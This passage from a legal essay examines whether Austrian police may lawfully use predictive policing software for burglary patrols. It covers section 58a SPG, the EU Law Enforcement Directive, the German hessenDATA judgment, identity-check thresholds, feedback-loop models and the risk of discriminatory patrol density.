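The references to patrols and crime analysis have been in the text from the start. Both appear in the Bundesministerium für Inneres' *Entwurf eines Bundesgesetzes, mit dem das Sicherheitspolizeigesetz geändert wird (SPG-Novelle 2006)* (2005), which the ministry sent out for comment on 28 September 2005, and in the subsequent government bill. The bill replaced the draft's vague reference to procedural data with the file number, unit and officer in charge, but left the passage on patrols and analysis unchanged. In 2018 the Nationalrat's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Sicherheitspolizeigesetz, die Straßenverkehrsordnung 1960 und das Telekommunikationsgesetz 2003* replaced the whole section to fit the new data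 protection terminology, but kept the passage.

The ministry therefore did not add patrols or analysis to the section later to legalise forecasting software. But it is also hard to argue that parliament knowingly approved such software in 2005, because it was regulating an existing database and the Trend Monitoring System came only two years later.

The bill's notes are the best evidence that parliament has nevertheless authorised forecasting. According to Parlament Österreich, the Monitor should help the police to recognise current hot spots in good time, across district boundaries, and to plan patrols much more efficiently. The notes give burglaries at dusk as an example of a pattern that analysts could look for. Police who plan next week's patrols around last week's hot spots assume that the hot spots will last a little longer. That assumption is a forecast, even if nobody calculates it.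 A near-repeat program makes the same assumption explicit, and the word "analysis" does not limit the police to mapping past crimes.

On the narrower reading, parliament authorised a database but did not decide whether the police may use it for forecasting. The notes call the Monitor an information tool with data updated daily. They describe how analysts can recognise a series, link offences to groups of offenders and compare months to see whether a measure worked, but they don't mention probabilities or models. Section 58a doesn't specify which methods of analysis the police may use, how accurate they must be or who checks them. The Nationalrat was more precise in section 58d, which permits the analysis of personal data only about killings, violent sexual offences and certain related cases, and lists the permitted data separately for each group of people.

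The comparison with section 58d is weaker than it looks, because a legislature has good reason to take more care when the police analyse data about particular people than when they count burglaries. The 2018 amendment doesn't help either side much. Defenders can point out that parliament left the text unchanged a year after the interior minister told it the police were using a forecasting method against burglary. But most members were presumably voting on data protection terminology and may not have considered section 58a.

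The notes justify deletion after 18 months on the ground that the analysis of a series or a group of offenders has usually finished or led nowhere by then. The drafters were thinking of crimes linked by their offenders, which suits near-repeat forecasting, but risk terrain modelling needs a longer record. In December 2026 the Monitor reaches back only to June 2025, so it contains one complete winter season of burglaries and the beginning of another. With burglaries at their 2024 level, it would hold about 6,930 × 1.5 ≈ 10,400 residential burglaries for the whole country, which is not much data for distinguishing permanently risky streets from those that had unusually many burglaries in one winter.

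After the 18 months, the police could probably still keep monthly counts for large areas or a model's weights, such as the 1.5 for a nearby park, because neither reveals who was burgled. They could not keep a list of addresses, even if they called it a model.

On data protection, the broader reading of section 58a is more convincing for near-repeat forecasting. The program uses listed data for a named purpose, and it does more systematically what analysts were expected to do anyway, according to the notes. For risk terrain modelling, the section covers using data on recent burglaries to set the weights. It doesn't list income or building stock, but anonymous statistics on these don't need to be listed. The police would need another legal basis to add personal data from elsewhere, such as residents' registration records.

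Section 58a also slightly weakens the permissive argument, because parliament would not have needed to permit the processing of crime reports for organising patrols if the duty to patrol and the general rule in section 28a were enough on their own. A careful defender of the software should cite section 58a as the basis for processing the data and section 28a only as the basis for sending out the patrol.

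### What the Law Enforcement Directive requires

EU law requires the same division. Under Article 8 of the Directive, the police may process personal data only if this is necessary for one of their tasks and has a basis in law. The national law must specify at least the objectives and purposes of the processing and the personal data to be processed. Section 58a does this for crime records, but the duty to patrol in section 5 SPG doesn't mention data, so it cannot be the legal basis for the database.

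Under the general principles in Article 4, data must be accurate, relevant and not excessive for their purpose, and the police may not keep them in identifiable form for longer than necessary. The family reported the burglary so that the police would look for the burglar, and patrol planning is a different purpose. Article 4 allows such reuse within police work if the law authorises it and it is necessary and proportionate, so the police may use the place, time and method of the burglary to plan patrols. Section 58a also allows them to store a suspect's nationality, but that doesn't make it necessary for every analysis. Its use in patrol planning is harder to justify, since a near-repeat program can work without it.

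Article 10 of the Directive protects especially sensitive data, including data that reveal ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health or sex life. The police may process such data only where strictly necessary and with appropriate safeguards, and normally only if the law authorises it. Section 51 SPG, which the Nationalrat also rewrote in 2018, repeats the condition of strict necessity. Nationality is not on the Directive's list, although it may sometimes reveal someone's ethnic origin.

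If the police feed the program the share of residents with a migration background in a large district, they use no personal data, so Article 10 does not apply. Yet the program could still send patrols to a district because of who lives there. The ban on discrimination has to cover that case, since data protection law does not.

Article 11 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on the person whose data the police process, or significantly affect that person, unless the law authorises them with safeguards that include at least a right to human intervention. In the burglary case a shift supervisor decides whether to send a car, so the decision is not solely automated. Adensamer and Klausner find this only partly reassuring, because people often accept a system's suggestions without question, sometimes against their better judgement.

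Article 11 probably would not reach a patrol plan even if the supervisor approved every flag without looking at it. The program uses data about recent burglary victims and occasionally a suspect, but the patrol mostly encounters other people, and a passing police car changes nobody's legal position. If an officer stops someone, that is a separate human decision. Frequent patrols may significantly affect the residents of a street, but the residents would still have to show that the decision to patrol there rested on processing of their own data. Residents of a farmhouse that is alone in its grid cell are the most likely to be able to show this.

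### The German judgment of 16 February 2023

The German case law concerns much more intrusive software than a burglary map. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), the state of Hesse bought the US company Palantir's analysis platform Gotham in 2017 and ran it under the name hessenDATA. In 2018 the state legislature created a specific legal basis, section 25a of the Hessian police act. Hamburg adopted a very similar provision in 2019 but had never applied it by the time of the ruling.

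The Hessian platform automatically drew on three police databases, one of them a case management system for all proceedings. It also used telephone traffic data and the contents of seized mobile phones. The platform was open to 2,099 people, who used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In 12,000 of these, the police relied on the provision's first alternative, which allowed analysis as a precaution against serious offences. The other 2,000 concerned averting a danger. Both states' laws let the police search for connections between people, groups, organisations and objects, and analyse stored data statistically.

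The Court held the precautionary alternative unconstitutional in both states. It declared Hamburg's version void and allowed Hesse to keep using its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under much stricter conditions. The police needed specific facts suggesting that a particularly serious offence had already been committed, and had to expect similar offences that would endanger people or the state. They also had to justify each analysis in writing. The power to analyse data to avert a danger remained in force because the complaints were inadmissible on that point.

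The Court starts from the broad principle that automated analysis of stored data interferes with the right to informational self-determination of anyone whose personal data go into it. This is the German constitutional right to control the use of one's own data. The state has to justify the interference in two respects. First, the limits that applied when the police collected the data still matter, so the police cannot freely reuse the results of a phone tap. Second, the analysis may burden people more than the original collection did, which requires its own justification.

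How strong the justification must be depends mainly on the type and amount of data and on the permitted methods. DSK's *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023), a resolution of the German data protection authorities, highlights the same factors. If the interference is serious, the police may analyse the data only when there is at least an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest. The legislature may waive that threshold only if it restricts the data and methods enough to make the interference substantially less severe. If the analysis adds no separate burden, only the ordinary limits on the purposes for which the data may be used apply. The legislature must set the basic limits on data and methods itself, but the administration may work out the details if it documents and publishes them.

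### From hessenDATA to crime counts

These factors allow patrol-steering software to be placed on the same scale. In the last row of the table, only the hessenDATA entry reflects a case the Court decided. The other entries apply the Court's criteria to cases it did not decide.

| | hessenDATA | Near-repeat program using the Security Monitor | Program that receives only anonymous counts |
|---|---|---|---|
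| Data | Several police databases, telephone data, contents of seized phones | Reported offences with place, time and method | Number of burglaries per area and week |
| People whose data go in | Anyone in the connected databases, including people suspected of nothing | Burglary victims, sometimes suspects | Nobody |
| Result | Connections between people, organisations and objects | Flagged areas | Flagged areas |
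| Weight of the interference | Serious | Slight | None at this stage |

A near-repeat program that analyses identifiable addresses falls under the Court's broad principle. Since the 2023 judgment, the German opinions that rest place-based forecasting on the general police task alone hold only if the data are anonymous before the program analyses them. Otherwise the analysis is an interference, although a slight one, and needs a statutory basis that deals with the data.

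The interference is slight because the program uses a few details from one kind of record and produces areas instead of information about people. It reveals nothing new about the burgled family, whose address the police already had. The strict threshold for hessenDATA therefore doesn't apply, and German police would not need an identifiable danger to life before calculating where burglaries cluster. The assessment would change if the program combined the burglary records with data about suspects' movements or contacts, even if it still produced only a map.

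The judgment does not bind Austria, but it provides a useful test for section 58a. The section does well on data, because it lists them and sets a deletion date, but less well on methods, because "crime analysis" could mean anything from a weekly count to a self-learning model. The open wording does little harm for a program that counts burglaries, but a single word is unlikely to be a sufficient limit if the analysis becomes more intrusive. Hamburg's legislature had replaced "analysis" with "interpretation" in its law, mainly to signal that it did not mean self-learning algorithms, and the Court still found the provision unconstitutional.

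Further cases may clarify how precisely a statute must regulate methods. GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, an overview by the German civil rights organisation behind the successful complaints, lists two constitutional complaints as pending in 2026:

- The complaint against Hesse's revised law dates from June 2024. GFF argues that the legislature again left essential rules to the police.
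- The complaint against Bavaria's law dates from July 2025 and concerns VeRA, another platform based on Gotham. According to GFF, the Bavarian police used it for at least a year without any legal basis.

In February 2026, the Court declined to hear a complaint lodged in October 2022 against North Rhine-Westphalia's law. The state had extensively amended the law in late 2025, so it would be rash to treat the refusal as approval of either version. None of these cases is about burglary maps. The Hessian case is closest to the Austrian question because it may show how much of the method a legislature can leave to the police when personal data are involved.

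If the program receives only anonymous counts, the German reasoning no longer applies to the forecast itself. The police still need a legal basis for turning reports into counts, which section 58a provides in Austria, and they must make sure the counts really are anonymous. If a cell contains only one farmhouse, a count of one burglary reveals who was burgled and in which week, whereas the same count in a cell with 500 homes doesn't identify the family. The police can address this by merging cells until each contains, say, at least 50 homes. In a city that may be one large building, but in a valley with 2.5 homes per square kilometre it is an area of 20 square kilometres, and flagging so large an area is not much help to a patrol.

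## What a forecast changes on the street

Section 58a may cover the data behind the map, but the permissive argument still depends on its fourth step, the claim that choosing where a patrol car drives interferes with nobody. In the burglary case, the car drove through the flagged streets and nothing happened. Suppose the next evening the officers see a man walking slowly past the houses and looking over the garden walls. They stop and ask for his papers. If the software had sent the car somewhere else, he would have walked on undisturbed.

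Defenders of the software can argue that officers need a separate legal power to stop someone, and that the forecast only explains why they were there. That is a good argument as long as the forecast doesn't make the stop easier to justify. It doesn't settle whether the extra patrols burden residents of the flagged area even when officers stop nobody.

### What an Austrian officer needs for an identity check

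In an identity check, officers establish a person's name, date of birth and address, and the person has to cooperate. JUSLINE's *§ 35 SPG Identitätsfeststellung* lists nine grounds for one, most of which concern situations such as missing children, barring orders or large sports events. For a patrol in a flagged area, these are the most relevant:

- Under no. 1, specific facts must suggest that the person is connected with a dangerous attack or can give information about one.
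- Under no. 2, there must be a strong suspicion (dringender Verdacht) that serious offences are taking place where the person is, or that offenders or suspects are hiding there.

A forecast can't satisfy no. 1, because it contains no facts about the man at the garden wall. Odd behaviour may not be enough either. In Landesverwaltungsgericht Steiermark (2019), the Styrian administrative court held that someone's watching parked cars did not yet suggest preparation for an offence, because there were many other explanations. The court declared the check unlawful, although it took place at about 7.30 on a November evening, when a patrol might well be looking out for thieves. In Landesverwaltungsgericht Wien (2019), even fireworks in a car close to a demonstration did not justify an identity check without a concrete suspicion.

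The Austrian case that most resembles a near-repeat forecast dates from 1996. During a break in a train journey, a man went into a block of flats in the Styrian village of Selzthal to copy a housing association's address from the noticeboard. A resident called the gendarmerie. The officer who responded knew that a man had harassed schoolchildren in a neighbouring village a few days earlier and that the local school was only 200 to 300 metres away, so he asked the visitor for his papers. Much like near-repeat software, the check was based on the assumption that an unknown offender who had struck nearby might do so again. The regional tribunal first upheld the check but was overruled by the Administrative Court. In UVS Steiermark (1998), the tribunal then declared the check unlawful because the law does not provide for identity checks to prevent an attack that is merely probable.

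A forecast looks more likely to satisfy ground no. 2, because that ground starts from the place. According to the Administrative Court (VwGH 2021), it covers offences punishable by more than one year in prison, which include residential burglary. Two headnotes from VwGH (1998) establish that officers need no concrete suspicion against the person whose identity they want to establish, but do need a concrete suspicion that someone is committing serious offences. So the officers don't have to connect the man with a burglary, but they do need some sign that burglaries are actually happening where he is.

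A flag is not such a sign. In the invented town, a flagged neighbourhood of 500 homes can expect 0.22 burglaries a week. Even if they all happened in the four hours around dusk each day, or 28 hours a week, that would be 0.22 / 28 ≈ 0.008 per hour. So when the patrol car arrives, the chance of a burglary somewhere in the neighbourhood within the next hour is below one per cent.

VwGH (2000), the ruling on places with frequent past offences, shows that someone whom the police stop merely because of where he is can be lawfully arrested for resisting, even if the identity check was unlawful. One evening in July 1994, two men strolled very slowly across a Vienna square that the officers knew as a drug market. They kept turning round and spoke to young people standing about. An officer asked for identification, and one of the men refused, knocked her hand away and tried to run. The court considered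 the identity check unlawful, but he lost on this point because he had not challenged it in his original complaint. The court upheld his arrest for resisting the officers and objected only to how long they had held him.

Officers must also give the correct reason when the person asks for it. The 2021 decision concerned a journalist at a demonstration in Carinthia. The regional court accepted that no. 1 would have justified checking his identity, but declared the check unlawful because the officer had cited no. 2, which did not apply. The VwGH rejected the police authority's appeal as inadmissible. An officer who explains a stop by citing the burglary map risks the same result, even if the man had been trying door handles.

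A forecast might still tip the balance in a borderline case by making an ambiguous observation look slightly more suspicious, but the effect should be small. If one in 200 people who look over garden walls in that street on an ordinary evening is planning a burglary, a flag that doubles the risk raises this to about one in 100, and the other 99 still have some other reason for looking. Officers who treat the flag as strong evidence would misjudge the probability as well as the law.

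The thresholds leave more room for informal contact. According to VwGH (1998), section 35 does not apply when an officer asks for someone's details without claiming that the person must answer. Officers could therefore ask everyone they meet in a flagged area. The VwGH (1998) headnote on milder measures limits this somewhat, since a measure can count as an identity check even without a formal order. But many people will not know whether they may walk on, and refusing may attract attention.

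Section 35 also contains a ground, no. 7, that depends heavily on location. It allows officers to check people along international transit routes if the circumstances are typical of cross-border crime. A program that forecast car theft could send more patrols to these roads, where officers already need less to justify a check, though the forecast itself would not lower the threshold.

### Where a location counts for more

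German police law gives officers broader powers to check people. In North Rhine-Westphalia, for example, section 12 of the police act allows officers to check anyone at a place if facts justify the assumption that people arrange, prepare or commit offences of considerable importance there. Lawyers call these "dangerous places". Other states have similar rules, though the wording varies. The person checked need not have done anything suspicious, and the rule doesn't expressly require the additional concrete suspicion that the Austrian court reads into section 35.

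A forecast could help to establish that an area is legally a dangerous place. Past burglaries are facts, and a program that finds a pattern in them might support the assumption that burglars will return. The forecast would then not only direct patrols to the area but also help to make everyone there liable to an identity check. *Predictive Policing*, an article published by the German civil liberties organisation Humanistische Union, describes the new element in such forecasting as the continuous, automated production of risk areas without any specific cause. Under a dangerous-places rule, the people who may be checked without suspicion could therefore change every week with the map.

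German courts might not accept this. The rule requires facts about the place, and a seven-day probability for several hundred homes is less specific than knowing that drug dealers meet at a particular spot. In 2015 Hamburg's Higher Administrative Court considered the state's power to stop people in police-designated "danger areas" unconstitutional, partly because it was too vague. A police force that let software draw the boundaries would face the same objection.

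In the United States, a location can contribute to the "reasonable suspicion" that officers need for a brief stop. In the leading case, *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), a man in a Chicago neighbourhood known for drug dealing saw police arrive and ran. Officers caught him and found a gun. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that his unprovoked flight in a high-crime area justified the stop, but repeated that being in such an area is not enough by itself. The dissenting judges pointed out that innocent people may have good reasons to run from the police.

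American courts have no settled definition of a high-crime area, so they may have only an officer's general impression of a neighbourhood to go on. The law professor Andrew Ferguson addressed this problem in a 2012 article on forecasts and reasonable suspicion. He argued that a forecast alone cannot justify a stop, but that courts would probably treat it as one factor among others, as they do informants' tips and high-crime areas. If the software forecasts a burglary on a particular block one afternoon and an officer sees someone there at that time carrying a crowbar, the forecast and the observation support each other.

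On this view, the forecast must match what the officer sees. A burglary forecast is of little use in assessing a teenager who seems to be selling drugs, as is an afternoon forecast at midnight. The quality of the underlying research matters too. In *Policing Predictive Policing*, Ferguson (2017) traces the move from forecasting places of property crime to forecasting places of violent crime, and then to lists of people. He considers the research on property crime fairly rigorous but finds no equivalent research for the step to violent crime.

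Police in Los Angeles received forecasts for boxes of about 500 by 500 feet, which are much more precise than "a high-crime neighbourhood". This precision would narrow officers' discretion only if courts let the absence of a flag count against a stop as readily as they let its presence count in favour. Otherwise, officers could still treat half a city as suspicious and would have an additional argument for stops inside the box.

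Koch (2023), in *Predictive Policing und Gefahrenkategorien*, approaches the matter from the German categories of danger, because these determine what officers may do. She regards suspected danger (Gefahrenverdacht) as the most important category for predictive policing. In such a case the police have indications of a danger but don't yet know whether it exists. The usual response is to investigate whether there is one. Koch distinguishes these kinds of forecast:

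| Forecast | About places | About people |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | Rough area and period | A group of people |
| Precise | Specific place and time | A particular person |

She examines whether loose forecasts amount to a classic suspected danger, and whether precise ones amount to what she calls a "concretised" suspected danger. The near-repeat flag for 500 homes over seven days is a loose forecast about a place. A forecast for one building between five and six o'clock would be precise, but burglary data hardly allow such precision.

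Koch's scheme helps explain why lawyers can disagree about predictive policing without contradicting each other, since they may have different outputs in mind. But it would give an Austrian officer little help. Even if a precise forecast gave the police reason to investigate a danger, an identity check would still need a ground in section 35, and the tribunal in the Selzthal case rejected checks against merely probable attacks.

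### Whether dense patrol is itself a burden

In a hypothetical example, a patrol car passes through a street once a day, and officers check one person for every 20 passes. When software flags the street, passes rise to six a day. A near-repeat flag lasts seven days, which adds 35 passes and about two checks. If a risk terrain model flags the same street all year, it adds 5 × 365 / 20 ≈ 91 checks. All of these checks may be lawful, but if officers misjudge the legal threshold in one check out of ten, the street gets about nine more unlawful checks a year than it would without the flag.

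The ordinary concept of interference does not capture this accumulation well, because it applies to each pass and each check separately. An Austrian resident can complain about police conduct that involves neither command nor coercion. According to the VwGH, the legislature introduced this option to close gaps in legal protection. But the resident would still have to say which of her rights the police had violated. There is no right to a street without police cars, and many residents would object if the patrols stopped.

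Visible presence can still become an interference if it is intimidating enough. In 2017 the German Federal Administrative Court treated a fighter jet's flight about 114 metres above a protest camp as an interference with freedom of assembly, although the pilot gave no orders. A police car at dusk is far less intimidating. A van that stands outside the same house every evening while its officers watch who comes and goes comes closer to an interference, and by then the officers are observing particular people. So the fourth step holds for ordinary patrols, including fairly frequent ones, but not for every use of police presence that software might recommend.

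The burden also depends on who encounters the patrol. *New Technology, Old Injustice* (Ferris and Lyall, 2025), a report for the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, lists surveillance, questioning, searches and identity checks among the possible consequences in places that software marks as hot spots. It also cites the French human rights ombudsman's finding that young men perceived as Black or Arab were 20 times more likely to be stopped than the rest of the population. If officers already choose unequally whom to stop, an additional patrol increases the number of unequal stops even when the forecast is accurate.

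Their evidence supports this concern but does little to measure the software's contribution. The French figure is alarming, but it covers police stops in general, whether or not forecasting software was involved. Measuring the software's effect would require the number of checks inside and outside flagged areas, which AlgorithmWatch did not give, ideally per resident and per patrol hour, from before and after the police adopted the software.

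### How patrols can create the records that attract them

If residents of one district see more patrols, the police will normally point to the crime records. That answer is sufficient only if the records do not themselves depend on earlier patrols. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) discusses an explanation of why the earthquake model behind some forecasting programs does not transfer well to crime. Seismographs are everywhere and register an earthquake wherever it happens, whereas some crimes come to light only because an officer sees them, and the program determines where officers patrol.

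Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed this with an urn that contains coloured balls. Each ball is a crime record, red for district A and black for district B. Every day works as follows:

1. Someone draws a ball at random, and the only officer goes to the district of that colour.
2. The ball goes back into the urn.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. The district without an officer adds nothing.

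Suppose both districts have the same true crime rate, but the urn starts with 60 records from A and 40 from B, perhaps because of an old police campaign in A. The officer then goes to A on 60 per cent of days and finds 60 per cent of the new crimes there, so A's expected share of the records stays at 60 per cent. After 1,000 discoveries, the expected count is 660 to 440. The difference has grown from 20 records to 220, so anyone who reads only the totals would wrongly see growing evidence that A has more crime.

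These are averages. In any single run, A's share drifts at first and then settles. Ensign and colleagues show that its long-run value follows a beta distribution determined only by the starting numbers. With 60 and 40 records, A's share settles between roughly 50 and 70 per cent in about 95 per cent of runs. With 6 and 4 records, the range is about 30 to 86 per cent, because a few chance discoveries early on can determine the outcome. Running the system for longer does not correct the split, even though the rates are equal.

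The result is worse if the police always go to the district with more records. A gets every patrol and every new record, so after 100 discoveries the count is 160 to 40, and after 1,000 it is 1,060 to 40. A start of 51 to 49 would have the same effect. Ensign and colleagues describe the American program PredPol as sending officers to the areas with the highest predicted intensity each day, which resembles this rule more than the random draw. Austria's deletion of records after 18 months would not help. If only patrols produced records, B's 40 would eventually disappear, and A would be the only district with any recorded crime.

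A further problem arises when the true crime rates differ between areas. If an officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B, B should get slightly more than half the patrols. Yet even with the random draw, B's share eventually approaches 100 per cent, because each visit to B produces a little more evidence for going there and nothing corrects the imbalance.

This is the paper's most striking result, but it can take a very long time to appear. In a simplified calculation that ignores chance, an urn that starts with 50 records from each district needs about 150,000 records before B gets two thirds of the patrols, which is too slow to concern any police force. It happens much sooner when the difference between the districts is larger. If B's rate is double A's, B reaches its correct share of two thirds after 200 new records and has 90 per cent by the time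 the urn holds about 4,500. The realistic danger is therefore that a district with somewhat more crime gets far more than its share of the patrols.

Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discounting what officers find in places they visit often. In the urn, a discovery in A is counted with a probability equal to B's current share of the records, and a discovery in B with a probability equal to A's share. When the records stand at 60 to 40, the officer visits A 60 per cent of the time and 40 per cent of the discoveries there count, which gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. For B, 0.4 × 0.6 is also 0.24, so equal crime now adds records at an equal rate. After 1,000 counted discoveries, on average 500 from each district, the expected totals are 560 to 540, or 51 per cent for A. The police would still investigate every crime but would leave some out of the forecast, and for this they would need reliable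 records of where their patrols had been.

Crimes that residents report dampen the loop, because they enter the records wherever the officer happens to be. If A has the lower crime rate, its long-run share x of the records is

x = (1 + k)/2 − √[((1 + k)/2)² − s·k]

Here s is A's true share of crime, and k is the weighted rate of reported crime in both districts together, divided by the weighted difference between their rates of discovered crime. Putting the rates of 10 and 11 per cent, and then 10 and 20 per cent, into this formula gives the following values.

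| Weight of residents' reports in the data | A's share at 10% v. 11% | A's share at 10% v. 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 46.4% | 26.8% |
| 90% | 47.5% | 32.5% |
| 100% (correct share) | 47.6% | 33.3% |

Ensign and colleagues emphasise that reports reduce the distortion but do not remove it. Its size also depends heavily on the type of crime. Burglary victims usually call the police, so a burglary forecast belongs near the bottom of the table, where the distortion is about one percentage point or less. Drug possession rarely has a victim to report it, so a drug forecast belongs near the top. If patrols deter burglars, they also reduce the number of new records in the flagged area, which counteracts the feedback loop. The feedback objection is therefore weak against the burglary forecasting that Austria is known to have used, but strong against extending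 the same software to offences that the police mostly discover themselves.

### What simulations and a field experiment found

In the best-known demonstration of the loop, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied PredPol's published algorithm to drug offences recorded by the police in Oakland, California. For comparison, they built a synthetic population of likely drug users from census and public health data. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the recorded offences were concentrated in poorer, largely non-white neighbourhoods. The algorithm would have directed police at Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac added further discovered offences in the places the algorithm selected, its forecasts concentrated on those places even more.

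Oakland's police did not carry out these patrols, so the study is evidence of how the algorithm behaves with that kind of data, not of what happened to residents. Drug offences were also the least favourable choice for the software, and a survey of drug use is an imperfect measure of the drug dealing that police may be looking for. These limits do not undermine the central finding that an algorithm can reproduce an enforcement pattern without using information about race.

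Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) studied real patrols in Los Angeles. On randomly assigned days, officers received 20 hot spots chosen either by an algorithm like PredPol's or by the police department's analysts. The proportions of arrests by racial and ethnic group did not differ significantly between the two methods. Officers made more arrests at the places the algorithm chose, but those places also had more crime. Adjusted for crime, the arrest rate there was lower or unchanged.

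This experiment is better evidence than a simulation on whether the algorithm made arrests more unequal than the analysts did, but it does not show that either method was fair. If the analysts relied on the same skewed records, both conditions would have had the same bias and the comparison would have missed it. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) adds that the experiment did not examine how police presence becomes concentrated after long use. Arrest data also leave out people whom officers stopped and let go. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, which is a reason to replicate the experiment, though randomisation makes the result harder to steer.

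Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, using crime records from 2018 and 2019, to compare a PredPol-type model with conventional hot-spot policing. Both methods developed feedback loops. The predictive model was fairer and more accurate on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so the ranking might reverse in a longer simulation. In some versions, including both methods when trained on all recorded crime, the bias sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods.

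The Baltimore result makes it hard to predict the direction of the bias from the software alone. It also weakens any argument that treats conventional police planning as a neutral baseline. An Austrian supervisor who uses a wall map to send cars to last month's crime scenes can create the same feedback loop, only more slowly.

Researchers disagree about what causes the distortion. Semsar and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Chapman and others ran PredPol on artificial crime data, including a set with crime spread at random. Clear hot spots had formed after 48 simulated days, which Chapman and others blamed on the model's assumptions. Semsar and colleagues object that police went to only ten regions, so these would have stood out even if the model had ranked all regions equally. When Chapman and others ran the random data without feedback, no hot spots formed. This suggests that the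 hot spots arose mainly because patrols were scarce and only patrols produced crime records.

A simulation for Bogotá by Akpinar and others, also described by Semsar and colleagues, produced unfair forecasts without any feedback from patrols. It used only crimes reported by victims, adjusted for how often people in each district report crime. Both a simple moving average and a more elaborate model predicted fewer hot spots in districts with low reporting rates than their true crime warranted. Burglary victims' calls, which dampen the feedback in the urn model, can therefore cause a different inequality. If people in one district mistrust the police, speak little German or have no insurance that requires a police report, the map will show their streets as safer than they are and direct patrols elsewhere.

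### When patrol density becomes discrimination

The Austrian ban on discrimination by the police applies even when they do not interfere with anyone's rights. Section 5 of the ministry's guidelines requires officers, when carrying out their tasks, to avoid anything that could give an impression of bias or be perceived as discrimination on grounds such as skin colour, ethnic origin or religion. Patrolling to prevent burglaries is one of those tasks, so a patrol plan that breaches the ban is not a "lawful" means under section 28a(2) SPG.

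If the program gives a street a higher score because foreigners live there, the breach is fairly clear. The harder case is a program that uses only burglary records but sends most of the extra patrols to a district with many immigrants. A neutral rule is indirectly discriminatory if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. The burglaries can be a justification. If the district has 30 per cent of the city's burglaries and gets 30 per cent of the patrols, the police have a good explanation.

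Suppose the district gets 45 per cent of the patrols instead, and the records also show 45 per cent of the crime there. If officers discovered much of that crime themselves, part of the figure reflects earlier patrols. To justify the patrols, the police would then need a measure that does not depend on where officers patrolled, such as reports from residents or a survey of victims. For burglary, they can get one fairly easily by leaving out the cases that patrols discovered. For drug offences, they may have no suitable measure, and would then struggle to show that the extra 15 percentage points are necessary.

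Testing the program only when the police buy it would not be enough, because the bias in the Baltimore simulation developed over months. *FairSense* (2025) simulates the long-term fairness of such systems, tracking how far districts' over-policing scores diverge and how much the gap grows. The police could also adjust the program. Semsar and colleagues mention a version by Mohler that penalises unequal treatment of demographic groups but loses some accuracy. Such an alternative makes it harder to argue that an unequal patrol plan was unavoidable. But equal patrols are not automatically fair either, because a district with twice as many burglaries has a reasonable claim to more protection.

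The European Convention on Human Rights, which has constitutional rank in Austria, gives stronger protection once officers stop someone. In *Wa Baile v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found discrimination in an identity check of a Black man at Zurich's main station. Article 14 of the Convention bans discrimination only in connection with another Convention right, such as respect for private life. An identity check based on skin colour can meet this condition, but the number of police cars in a street probably does not.

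In principle the ban covers patrol density, but it is difficult for residents to enforce. Someone who suspects that her district gets too many or too few patrols would have to compare it with districts that have similar crime, and only the police know how many patrols those districts get.

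## Whether software can widen a power while the statute stays the same

A burglary forecast built on residents' reports can send a patrol car down a street without restricting anyone's rights, so the permissive argument holds in the ordinary case. Adensamer and Klausner more or less grant this. Their main objection, from 2019, has four steps:

1. The software may be lawful under section 28a(2) SPG, depending on its set-up.
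2. It can still extend police powers significantly.
3. It also brings social risks.
4. The legislature, not the police, should therefore decide on its use.

Most of the argument's weight rests on step 2, which they assume without arguing for it.

They also give a weaker and a stronger version of their conclusion. In the legal analysis, they call such programs problematic as a matter of legal policy and write that the police should avoid using new software to extend powers significantly. At the end of the article, they write that the police *must* not extend existing powers in this way without a statutory basis, and they drop the word "significantly". The stronger version is hard to reconcile with step 1, because software that unlawfully extended a power could hardly be a lawful means under section 28a(2). Their reasons support only the weaker version, which is advice about who should decide.

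Part of the trouble is the word "power". A police force can't acquire a statutory permission (Befugnis) by buying a program. Read strictly, step 2 is false. But Adensamer and Klausner use the word loosely. They write of a Befugnis to patrol, although they also say that an ordinary patrol interferes with nobody, in which case it needs none. They probably mean what the police can do in practice, and software might change that in several ways:

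- *Authority*: officers may lawfully do something to people that they could not do before.
- *Reach*: officers use the same authority more often, in more places or on more people, because doing so has become cheaper or faster.
- *Control*: someone else now decides how officers use their authority, for instance the company that built the model instead of the shift commander.

In other areas of police work, the reach of police powers has clearly grown under unchanged statutes. Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, report that the Austrian police started using facial recognition under provisions on general video surveillance. They also mention that the US immigration agency ran facial recognition on databases with millions of driving licence photos. An officer could always compare two photographs by eye, but comparing one with several million is in practice a new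 activity. Step 2 is therefore plausible in principle, although these programs identify people and a patrol plan does not.

### Five ways of choosing a street

The table compares five ways of deciding where a patrol goes, from paper to full automation.

| | Authority over people (Austria) | Reach | Control over patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin map on the wall | Unchanged | What one supervisor can take in | Supervisor |
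| Analyst's list of hot spots | Unchanged | The whole city, when the analyst has time | Analyst and supervisor |
| PRECOBS | Unchanged | Every newly recorded burglary | Operator, using the vendor's method |
| Risk terrain model with income data | Unchanged | Every street, all year | Whoever chooses the factors and the threshold |
| System that issues and updates patrol orders | Unchanged | Every street, every shift | Whoever sets the system's goals |

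A forecast doesn't change police authority, because it can't supply the grounds that an Austrian identity check requires. It could widen authority only where the law already ties a power to a place, as the German rules on "dangerous places" do.

*Criminal Futures* (Egbert and Leese, 2021), a book based on three years of field research in Germany and Switzerland, reports that police departments there discussed whether officers could check people and vehicles in a risk area without probable cause. One interviewee said that a risk area is not a state of emergency and that officers may not check everyone in it.

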